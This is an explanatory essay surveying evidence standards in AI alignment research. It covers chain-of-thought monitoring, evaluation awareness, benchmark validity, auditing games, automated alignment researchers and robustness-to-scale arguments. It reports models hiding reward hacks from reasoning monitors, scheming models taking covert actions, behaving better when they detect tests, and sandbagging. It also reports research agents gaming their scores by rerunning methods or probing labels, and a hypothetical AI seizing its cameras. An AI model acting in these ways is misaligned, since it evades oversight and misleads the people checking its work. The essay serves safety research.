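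Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not lead to a production model. During training, language about hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen sharply. But signs of hacking in the finished solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

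If there were 100 hacks at the start, and the 26 percent rise was a rise in their number, there were 126 at the end. By this rough estimate, silent hacks quadrupled from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell by only a tenth, from about 89 to 80. Use of the wording fell much more than the number of open hacks, perhaps because the model wrote less about each one.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the amount of language about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning suppressed that language, but weaker evidence that the training caused the extra hacking, since models often learn more shortcuts as training goes on.

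Something similar may happen even when nobody sets out to change the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports training runs in which open models learned to cheat. When the training included a KL penalty, the models still cheated, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, possibly because the penalty kept it close to the starting model's reasoning, which sounded honest. Runs without the penalty produced more misaligned behaviour in other tests. A developer who looked only at those tests and the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty helped and missed the cheating.

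Written reasoning may also be more reliable evidence about some models than about others. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet.

To catch displacement, a judge can look for the problem in places the training didn't measure. If training penalized what a model wrote about shortcuts, the judge should inspect the finished work for shortcuts. If training penalized shortcuts that an automatic checker caught, a person should read a sample of the work that passed. This works only while developers keep the second measure out of training. If they train on it too, they need a third measure that they haven't trained on.

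### Models that recognize the test

Models can often tell when someone is testing them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that frontier models, when asked, distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. This ability, called evaluation awareness, makes any safety result less reliable if the model behaves better when it thinks it is in a test.

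Models' awareness of being tested is a particular problem for anti-scheming training, which OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research published in September 2025. Scheming means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, and the researchers tracked it by measuring covert actions, which a model conceals from the people it works for. *A Model Organism* reports that Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed the rate of covert actions by adding thoughts about being tested to the models' reasoning or removing them. Because this awareness affected the rate, covert actions may not fall as much in use as they do in tests.

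A model may behave better because it suspects it is being tested. How much of an improvement this explains depends on how often the model suspects a test before and after training. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs in which the model suspects a test | 20% | 80% |
| Covert actions when it suspects a test | 2% | 1% |
| Covert actions when it doesn't | 12% | 6% |
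| Covert actions over all test runs | 10% | 2% |

The overall rate of covert actions fell by four-fifths, from 10 percent to 2, but it only halved in the runs where the model didn't suspect a test, which are probably the most like real use. If the model had still suspected a test in 20 percent of runs after training, the overall rate would have been 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6, or 5 percent. Better behaviour therefore accounts for 5 points of the 8-point fall, and greater suspicion for the other 3.

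This calculation can also mislead, because a model may suspect a test mainly when the scenario is crude, and a crude scenario may give it less reason to misbehave. It is better to change the model's awareness of being tested directly and hold everything else fixed, as Schoen and colleagues did.

The research since then is mixed. *A Model Organism* cites Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that models which mention being tested often behave more safely, and Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), whose results suggest that knowledge about evaluations can make a model safer even if it never mentions them. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) added and removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers. Earlier, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal awareness of being tested and found that the effect varied in size and even direction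 between models. Developers therefore can't apply a standard correction for awareness and have to measure its effect for each model and each test.

Researchers need to say what they measured. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 open models that examined whether the models were detecting a test or only reacting to the format of the questions, and whether detection changed their behaviour. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness involved. For example, a model that answers multiple-choice questions more cautiously than chat messages may be reacting to the format without recognizing a test.

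A model's awareness of being tested is hardest to find when the model never mentions it. Some researchers study this with a model that adds type hints, short notes about what data a piece of code expects, when it thinks a task is a test. The hints can then reveal its awareness when its reasoning doesn't. Developers shouldn't try to solve this by penalizing talk of tests in the reasoning. Judging by what happened to talk of hacking in Google's run, the model might stop mentioning tests but still recognize them.

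### Tests that measure something else

A test score might not measure safety even if the model doesn't know it is being tested and answers every question honestly. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. They developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and a model's honesty or harmlessness is much like those traits.

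For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 percent of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The reviewers singled out alignment benchmarks as often having contested targets, such as harmlessness. Refusing to discuss drug overdoses might pass one harmlessness test but fail another because a worried parent needs the answer. A technique that makes a model more cautious would then raise its score on the first test and lower it on the second.

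Only 53.4 percent of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many developers took questions from whatever source was convenient. The review gives the example of mathematics questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score wouldn't predict how a model does with larger ones. A safety test built from old jailbreak prompts has the same defect if people now use different tricks.

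Just 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Suppose one version of a model fails on 20 of 200 random prompts, and a new version fails on 14 of another 200. The failure rate has fallen from 10 to 7 percent. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.07 × 0.93/200) = 0.028

which puts the 95 percent interval between a fall of 8.5 points and a rise of 2.5. The technique may have done nothing.

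The review's exact percentages are less certain than its general finding that most benchmarks have some weakness. A second expert checked 46 of the papers, and the two reviewers' agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76 percent of the time. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include many of the safety tests that developers rely on.

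*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two checks that go back to the 1950s. A test's scores should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same property and only weakly with scores on tests of other properties. If two honesty tests correlate at 0.3 with each other and at 0.8 with mathematics scores, they are probably both measuring general capability rather than honesty.

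A valid test can also become invalid. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally sound. But models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because their training data included the original ones. A published set of harmful requests can also end up in training data, and a model that has learned to refuse those requests may still answer new ones.

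### Why a clean record proves so little

These problems are worse for safety than for ability. One correct proof is enough to show that a model can prove a theorem, but showing that it will never help with a poisoning requires ruling out every way of asking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes this as one of two differences between alignment and ordinary AI research. The other is that ordinary research reports average performance, while alignment has to limit the worst case. A model that passes 99.9 percent of its tests may be excellent by the usual standard, but judging its safety means examining the 0.1 percent it fails.

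Even perfect results leave a lot of room for failure. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3 percent. For a model that handles a million similar requests a day, that would mean 3,000 failures a day. To lower that figure to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure. These estimates also assume that the tests resemble real use, which will be false if users attack the model or if it recognizes the tests.

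Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can be conclusive for a general-purpose system, and aims for claims that outsiders can check and dispute. The more harm a mistake could do, the more evidence a claim should require. Someone exploring an early idea need only label guesses as guesses and disclose uncertainties and conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures needs more, including an independent replication or an adversarial test. This seems sensible, because applying the strictest standard to everything would stop most early research.

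To see how far current work is from that standard, Navaie examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. With no cases in n papers, the upper end of the 95 percent interval Navaie used is

1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

which for ten papers is 27.8 percent. Four of the ten reported worst-case or adversarial results, with an interval from 16.8 to 68.7 percent. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some substance.

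Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. That is probably right, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. Navaie coded the papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The count also misses some verification, because a new paper can't cite a replication that others publish a year later. Finally, the interval allows for verification in a quarter of papers, which would not be so rare.

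The 40 percent figure is even weaker evidence about the field as a whole. The sample consisted of four papers on RLHF, three on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), two on the inner workings of models and one on robustness. The red-teaming and robustness papers were the only ones that reported worst-case results, and all four did. If Navaie had picked six papers on red-teaming and only one on RLHF, the figure would probably have been about 70 percent. The split between topics is a more useful finding. If it also appears in the larger study, people who develop training methods are leaving the search for worst cases to a separate group of specialists.

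### The checks in order

A judge can make the early checks by reading a paper carefully, but the later ones need new experiments and help from other people. This order makes sense because there is no point in attacking a test that measures the wrong thing.

1. Write down the claim so that a result could contradict it. Athalye and colleagues suggest naming the accuracy, the limit on the attacker's changes and what the attacker knows. For a chatbot, name the behaviour, the setting and the highest acceptable failure rate.
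2. Read some of the test questions and some of the failures. Decide whether they are examples of the property in the test's name, and whether the scores agree with other tests of that property more than with general capability.
3. Calculate how large a difference chance could produce, then repeat the test with questions that were written after training ended.
4. Give the testers a model with a known flaw. If they don't find it, their clean results on other models mean little.
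5. Look for the failure in places that training couldn't see, and compare the result with a run that left the technique out.
6. Change whether the model believes it is in a test, and report its behaviour separately for each condition.
7. Fix the final version of the technique and let skilled people attack it with full knowledge of how it works. Count a case as a failure if any of their attacks succeeds. If the developers then change the technique, start this step again.
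8. Ask a team with no stake in the result to repeat the main experiment, and publish what they find even if the improvement disappears.

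## Comparing techniques by a shared number

Two safety techniques can both pass careful tests and still be hard to rank. A debate experiment measures how often a judge chose the right answer. Work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may instead measure how accurately a method reconstructs the model's internal signals. No calculation converts one result into the other, so funders and laboratories mostly choose between research areas by argument and reputation.

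Some other parts of machine learning measure progress with a number that nearly everyone accepts. Researchers who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and those who make models run faster measure speed. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, argued that alignment has no such number, so newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which research directions are succeeding, and the field relies on a few prominent people who don't all agree. Marks proposed a number for alignment auditing, the part of the field that examines models for hidden or unintended behaviour.

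### Planting a flaw and looking for it

Researchers test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known flaw. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In the best-known game, Anthropic researchers trained a model to do whatever reward models rate highly, even when the ratings make no sense, and to conceal this aim. They invented biases for the reward models, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Three of four human teams discovered the aim. The fourth failed; it could only send the model prompts, without seeing its internals or training data. Marks estimated that the model took 8 to 12 person-months to build, though he thought a second one would take 1.5 to 3.

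Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an investigator agent that found the hidden aim in 13 percent of its runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fix on an early guess. When the researchers added an outer loop that combined the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

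Boyer (2025) writes in reading-group notes on that work that the agent combined ten reports. If the runs were independent, at least one of the ten reports would contain the right answer about 75 percent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The combining agent therefore probably received the right answer fairly often and did not choose it.

The researchers also varied the agent's tools. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, were key to winning. According to Boyer's notes, the agent won 44 percent of the time with its best set of tools and seems to have needed at least one of these two kinds. But this game suits search tools unusually well because its designers trained the model on documents that more or less stated its flaw, so an agent that found one had nearly won. A model that picked up a bad aim by accident might have no such document in its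 training data. The researchers also developed their agent on the same game they used to test it.

### The proposal and the objections to it

Under Marks's proposal, auditing researchers would build tools that raise agents' success rate on a standard set of games. Model diffing, for example, looks for differences between two versions of a model. Its developers usually try a method on some models and see whether the results look right. Marks would give the method to an agent and measure whether the agent more often discovers, for instance, that a model trained on insecure code has become broadly misaligned.

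Marks noted that only one high-quality game for open-ended audits existed at the time, so researchers would have to build many more and keep updating them as AI changed. He also feared that researchers would develop tools that work only on model organisms, so he suggested adding released models whose flaws users had already found, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering people.

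Richard Ngo, who formerly worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the whole idea of comparing techniques by a shared number. Ngo argued that the larger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. Biologists before Darwin could list their unsolved problems, but predicting which ones evolution would solve was about as hard as coming up with the theory. Ngo traced the alignment problem itself partly to machine learning researchers' habit of trying to improve numbers instead of explaining how models think. Ngo thought any measure designed now would be a poor proxy, and that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they mislead people.

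Marks agreed with Ngo about bad metrics, but Ngo had not said what was wrong with the particular metric Marks had proposed. Marks also thought that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to validate an insight. For example, physicists in 1945 showed that they understood the atom by causing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Marks added that Ngo's argument, if it worked, would count against giving researchers any concrete problem, scored or not.

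The example of the bomb supports only part of Marks's case, because the physicists had their theory before they built the weapon. A score can provide evidence for or against an idea that somebody already has, but Ngo was worried about which ideas people will look for. A field that hires and funds by one score will probably produce fewer ideas that would have to be judged by a different score. The score suits what Kuhn called normal science, which is research within an accepted framework. How much harm this does depends on how many researchers follow the score, and Marks offered it only to those who work on auditing.

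Ryan Greenblatt's main concern was that model organisms won't resemble the most dangerous cases. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so an auditor can learn a lot by questioning them, but Greenblatt didn't expect questioning to work on the systems that worried him most. *Auditing games for sandbagging* discusses models trained to underperform on tests unless the prompt contains a password. This training might leave a strong internal trace that makes them easy to catch. But their differences from real sandbaggers could also make games too hard, because password-locked models never need to work out when to underperform, while a real sandbagger probably would and could reveal itself in that reasoning.

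Fabien Roger thought that most of the difficulty and value lay in building good model organisms. He expected a tool's success rate on any one of them to be close to 0 or 100 percent. He therefore thought researchers should look for model organisms on which every existing method fails, then for a tool that clearly succeeds on them, and care less about raising an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 percent. Marks gave more weight to intermediate scores.

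### Results from 56 planted flaws

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, built a much larger set of games. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, using either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger form of training to stop the model confessing, which made 56 models in all (14 × 2 × 2). An investigator agent examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, and won a game if any of its ten final guesses was right.

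| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text instead of answering | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the investigator writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

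The three successful tools came with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat, at 34.5 to 35.0 percent, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Honesty steering hurt performance because it led models to report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. A tool's score therefore depends a good deal on the agent and on how the tool is packaged, and a better agent might reverse some of these rankings.

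The choice of model organisms matters just as much. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On those with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3.5 points. The tools would therefore show a gain of about 4 points on a test set with three weaker-training models for every stronger-training one, and a loss of about 1 point if the ratio were reversed. Nobody knows which mixture is closest to future models, so there is no neutral way to choose.

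Roger's expectation holds for some behaviours. The investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 14 or 15 with several of the tools. For other behaviours, the expectation holds only partly. With transcripts from Petri, the investigator noticed models deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but it found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Petri's average is lower than that of chat alone, but an auditor who could use both would still want Petri, so results for each behaviour are more useful to that auditor than the average.

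The AuditBench score also ignores false alarms, since nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without lowering it. In Quintanilla's terms, it measures effectiveness but not efficiency. Anthropic ran a blind game that did include sound models. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs among five models and accused neither of the other two. But the saboteurs did not try to hide, and someone who knew there were three and guessed at random would be right one time in ten.

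The results are more worrying for behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers gave a predictor agent a transcript, a behaviour that occurred in it, and a proposed change to the conversation, and asked for the probability that the change would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also make five calls to one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. Anthropic reports that agents with any of these tools did no better than an agent that saw only the transcript.

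This is close to what Marks feared, although the tasks differ. The predictor had to explain a visible behaviour, and the transcript may already contain most of the information needed to do that. An auditor has to discover a hidden behaviour. The study shows that researchers can score tools on natural behaviour by making the change and seeing what happens.

### Sparse autoencoders as a test case

*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* includes the sparse autoencoder (SAE) among those three tools. SAEs have been among the most studied interpretability tools, and their reputation has changed with the metric people used to judge them.

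As a language model reads a piece of text, it represents each word or word fragment as an activation, a list of thousands of numbers. Single numbers in the list rarely correspond to single ideas. A common explanation is that the model stores each concept as a direction, a particular combination of many numbers, which lets it hold more concepts than it has numbers. An SAE tries to recover those directions. It turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

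f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation x̂, and the second penalizes the use of many features. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has features in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two features, for a penalty of 7λ, or with a strength of 5 on the third alone, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single feature. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and give it a label such as "regulation".

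The obvious scores for an SAE are how few features it uses and how much of the variation in activations it explains. Neither score shows that the features match anything the model uses. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes tests with known true features, in which some design changes made the SAE explain more of the variation but track the true features less well.

In 2025, researchers judged SAEs on practical tasks instead. Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAE features with a linear probe for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, fitted to labelled examples. The probe did better, especially on kinds of request it had not seen, and the team lowered the priority of its SAE research. AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, tested whether methods could detect a given concept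 in a model's activations and steer the model towards it. SAEs were not competitive on either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer, and comparing average activations with and without the concept was among the strongest methods for detection.

In both tests, the target is specified in advance, which favours the simple baselines. A probe needs labelled examples of harmful requests, but an auditor looking for an unknown flaw has no labels. SAEs ought to be useful in that situation, and there is some evidence that they are. In the 2025 auditing game, human teams used SAE features to find the incriminating training documents. On one AuditBench model, SAE features about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, which raised its successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs.

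However, activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, succeeded on the same model in 14 of 16 runs, and prefilling with the helper model succeeded in 15. Across all types of model, SAEs gave Sheshadri and colleagues' agent little benefit. Sometimes the agent missed evidence that was there. For example, features about the input and output formats of programming contests appeared in a model that cheats by writing test answers into its code, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Anthropic found an SAE feature related to reinforcement learning that was active when a public copy of the hidden-aim model exploited its biases, but did not run a game to test whether the feature would have helped anyone.

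These results changed what many interpretability researchers expect of a method. By the end of 2025, DeepMind's team had adopted what it called a pragmatic approach. It chose a task that mattered for safety, tried the simplest method first, and used a more elaborate one only when the simple one wasn't good enough. Others set a higher standard for what counts as an explanation. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports a talk by Atticus Geiger, of the interpretability company Goodfire, who said that labelling a direction "deception" is no evidence that the direction does anything in the model. Geiger wants a causal account of each representation's role, and thinks many concepts have curved, many-dimensional shapes that a single direction can't capture.

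DeepMind judges interpretability as a practical tool, while Geiger judges it as a source of knowledge. The practical tests are a good reason to prefer probes as detectors, but a much weaker reason to stop trying to understand what a model represents.

### Scores that machines can raise

An agreed score also lets AI agents do the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weak model's judgements. The weak model stands in for humans who supervise a system more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

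PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the correct answers. If the teacher is 60 percent, the student is 75 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97, almost the whole gap, in five days for about $18,000. The comparison was uneven, since the humans adjusted existing methods while the agents could invent their own and worked 800 hours in total.

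The methods transferred less reliably. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the next best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results on code worse. Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's own training system to test a method on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had scored 0.78 earlier, but in this test the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspected they had set the method up poorly, but also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were found on.

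Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each benchmark they calculated the safety headroom closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 60 to 90 percent has closed 75 percent of its headroom, meaning its failures have fallen by three quarters. A model that improves from 10 to 77.5 percent gets the same score but still fails 22.5 percent of the time. The score is useful for comparing techniques, but it doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to use.

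Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. The geometric mean rewards methods that help on every benchmark. A method that closed 80 percent of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 53 percent.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the headroom. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in conversations with Petri. This is better evidence than most safety papers offer, but the original models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, so even the larger ones were small.

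For comparison, 28 safety researchers with published work on these failures had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the headroom on average, while six human proposals averaged 20 percent. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem. The geometric mean especially penalizes untested ideas, because the whole score is zero if a single benchmark doesn't improve. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on general capability and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

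The capability check was also looser than it sounds, because it rejected a method only when a drop was statistically clear. Losses of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, and five of them, including the one for deception, lowered those scores by 9.5 to 12 points. The headline score does not include this alignment tax.

Agents in the study mostly refined methods already favoured in the literature, and 98 percent of their attempts on sycophancy used one published technique. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as sufficiently novel, benchmark results were as good or better. In the Petri conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Starting agents from a human researcher's idea made no measurable difference.

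### When trying again costs almost nothing

A score is more trustworthy when each attempt to improve it takes substantial resources, because teams then make fewer attempts. If a team can make only five, its best result is probably close to the truth. But if agents try 150 equally good methods, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the top method will appear about 8 points better than it is. That bias is far too small to explain the gap between 85 and 20 percent on deception, but it could easily decide which of two similar techniques ranks first.

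Agents also exploit the error on purpose. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues collected. In 26 of those 39, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Wen and colleagues saw more inventive tricks. Their agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so an agent would learn the correct label by changing one answer and checking whether the PGR went up. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

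Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Testing on unfamiliar data, the usual defence, also failed in some cases. Tricks that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data worked on the harder problems that the researchers had set aside, presumably because those problems shared the patterns. This is overoptimization of a research score, and it can happen even when no one has trained a model to deceive.

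The better defence is to use several different tests and keep some hidden. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize. PostTrainBench, which the Seoul workshop report describes, scores AI agents on how well they train other models. An AI judge looks for cheating and gives any run it flags the untrained model's score. This removes the reward only for cheating the judge can recognize, so the reliability of the scores depends on how well the judge detects cheating.

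Anthropic expects evaluation rather than new ideas to become the bottleneck, and auditing games illustrate why. The 14 behaviours in AuditBench are public, so a tool that simply checked for those 14 would score very well but might find nothing in a new model. To keep the score meaningful, evaluators need new model organisms that the toolmakers haven't seen. Marks estimates that building a good one takes a researcher at least six weeks, while Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour to run.

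## Judging whether a gain will hold for much stronger systems

Almost every result in alignment research comes from models whose work people can still check. An auditing game has a known answer, and in a debate experiment researchers can compare the judge's verdict with the truth. But researchers most need techniques for systems whose work people can't check, where they might not discover that a technique had stopped working until the system had done serious harm. People who expect today's results to carry over to those systems will see better behaviour in current models as progress on the main problem, but others may see almost no progress.

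### Looking for the way a proposal breaks

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) suggested asking what happens to a proposal when the AI becomes more or less capable. A proposal is robust to scaling up if it doesn't rely on the AI being weak. One way to check this is to imagine the AI fully maximizing whatever it is optimizing for. RLHF does badly on this test, because the answer with the highest possible reward-model score is unlikely to be good.

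A proposal is robust to scaling down if it doesn't rely on the AI being very strong. Garrabrant imagined an AI that predicts people's reactions and takes only the actions they would approve of. It would be safe if its predictions were perfect, but small errors could compound as it based predictions on earlier ones, until it pursued something close to a random goal. The original theory of debate has a similar weakness, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

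Garrabrant also asked whether a proposal needs its parts to be equally strong. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for faults, and the first is much stronger, it will find plans whose faults the checker misses. Commenters worried less about this, because developers can train both parts the same way and measure any gap between them. That works for two debaters, but debate also relies on a judge that is deliberately weaker than the debaters.

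Garrabrant expected capabilities to grow quickly, which would leave little time to replace a technique that had stopped working. He conceded that robustness to scale is very hard to achieve and that developers may have to use fragile systems and avoid pushing them too far. To do that, they need to know where the limit is. They can find a chatbot reward model's limit by comparing its scores with a better measure of quality, but nobody has a better measure for work that no human can judge.

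Christiano set a stricter standard in a 2021 essay. He wanted training methods for which nobody could tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment, where the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject a method, even if its events are far from certain. He also rejected methods that would make an AI uncompetitive.

In one of his stories, an AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans they would rate highly. If it understands the world better than the raters, it might find a plan to secretly take over the cameras and show a wonderful future that isn't happening. The fake video could look better than any real future, so the AI would choose that plan.

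Debate and similar methods address this problem by giving the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed. Christiano then came up with a way these methods could fail. The AI might have learned its picture of the world through a search so large that no assistant could break it into steps a person could check. The assistants then couldn't show the raters what was happening off camera.

The stories can be wrong too. Christiano imagined an AI defeating a later proposal by simulating the world atom by atom, then realized that a computer can't do this for a world that contains the computer. This objection didn't rule out a version in which the AI used a cruder but still alien model of the world.

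By this standard, a technique is progress if it rules out a failure story that earlier techniques couldn't, so debate was an advance on RLHF before anyone had trained a model with it. The method is fast and doesn't require knowing what future AI will look like. Christiano guessed he had a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a strategy that held up against every failure story he could think of. He still expected practical work to eventually dwarf the theory.

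One objection to this standard is that any method fails under some conditions, and deciding which conditions are plausible is a matter of judgement, as one reviewer of the essay noted. The standard also ignores reductions in risk, so a method that fails in one plausible story out of ten is rated the same as one that fails in nine. This makes it a poor way to choose between two methods that both have weaknesses, though it is good for finding those weaknesses.

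### Whether the work addresses the hardest part

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to generalize to many new areas, while the good behaviour it learned in training will not. He calls this a sharp left turn, and compares it to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing but produced a species clever enough to invent birth control. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares went through other researchers' plans and asked whether each would help with this problem if it succeeded.

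Training AI systems to be truthful fails Soares's test unless there is some reason truthfulness would survive the sharp left turn when other trained habits don't. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions passes. Wentworth suspects the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so people might learn to recognize the concepts in an alien mind. Soares doubts this is true in the way the plan needs, but still counts the work as an attempt on the real problem.

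Soares praised research that he expected to fail, and wrote that he would start to feel hopeful if a hundred such projects were under way and their chances of success were mostly independent. If each had a 2 percent chance and they were fully independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 87 percent. He thought very few people were making such attempts, and predicted "death by problem not assailed".

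Soares wrote both sides of most of these exchanges himself and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans. More importantly, the sharp left turn may never happen. One critic pointed out that language models had improved fairly smoothly since GPT-3, and expected future advances to cause ordinary engineering problems without making existing alignment techniques useless. But Soares's theory, like Yudkowsky's argument about the reward button, predicts little warning before the turn, so smooth progress is only weak evidence against it.

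According to *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, many people feel that most safety work misses the hard part, but they agree less about what that part is. Anyone who applies Soares's test should therefore name the difficulty they mean, so that others can argue that it is imaginary or that a different one matters more.

### Counting progress in log-odds

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain not to survive advanced AI, and proposed a way to credit work that would probably fail. He measured contributions by how much they raise the log-odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the log-odds in bits are

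log₂(p / (1 − p))

An increase from 1 to 2 percent changes the odds from 1:99 to 1:49. An increase from 50 to 67 percent changes them from 1:1 to about 2:1. Each roughly doubles the odds, so each is a gain of about one bit, although the first adds 1 percentage point and the second adds 17.

Yudkowsky chose this unit because he thought the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, which becomes a straight line when plotted in log-odds. A pessimist and an optimist could then agree that a technique is worth one bit while disagreeing about whether it will save anyone. He gave Olah's interpretability research this kind of credit, though he expected it to produce at best a speculative warning that managers would ignore.

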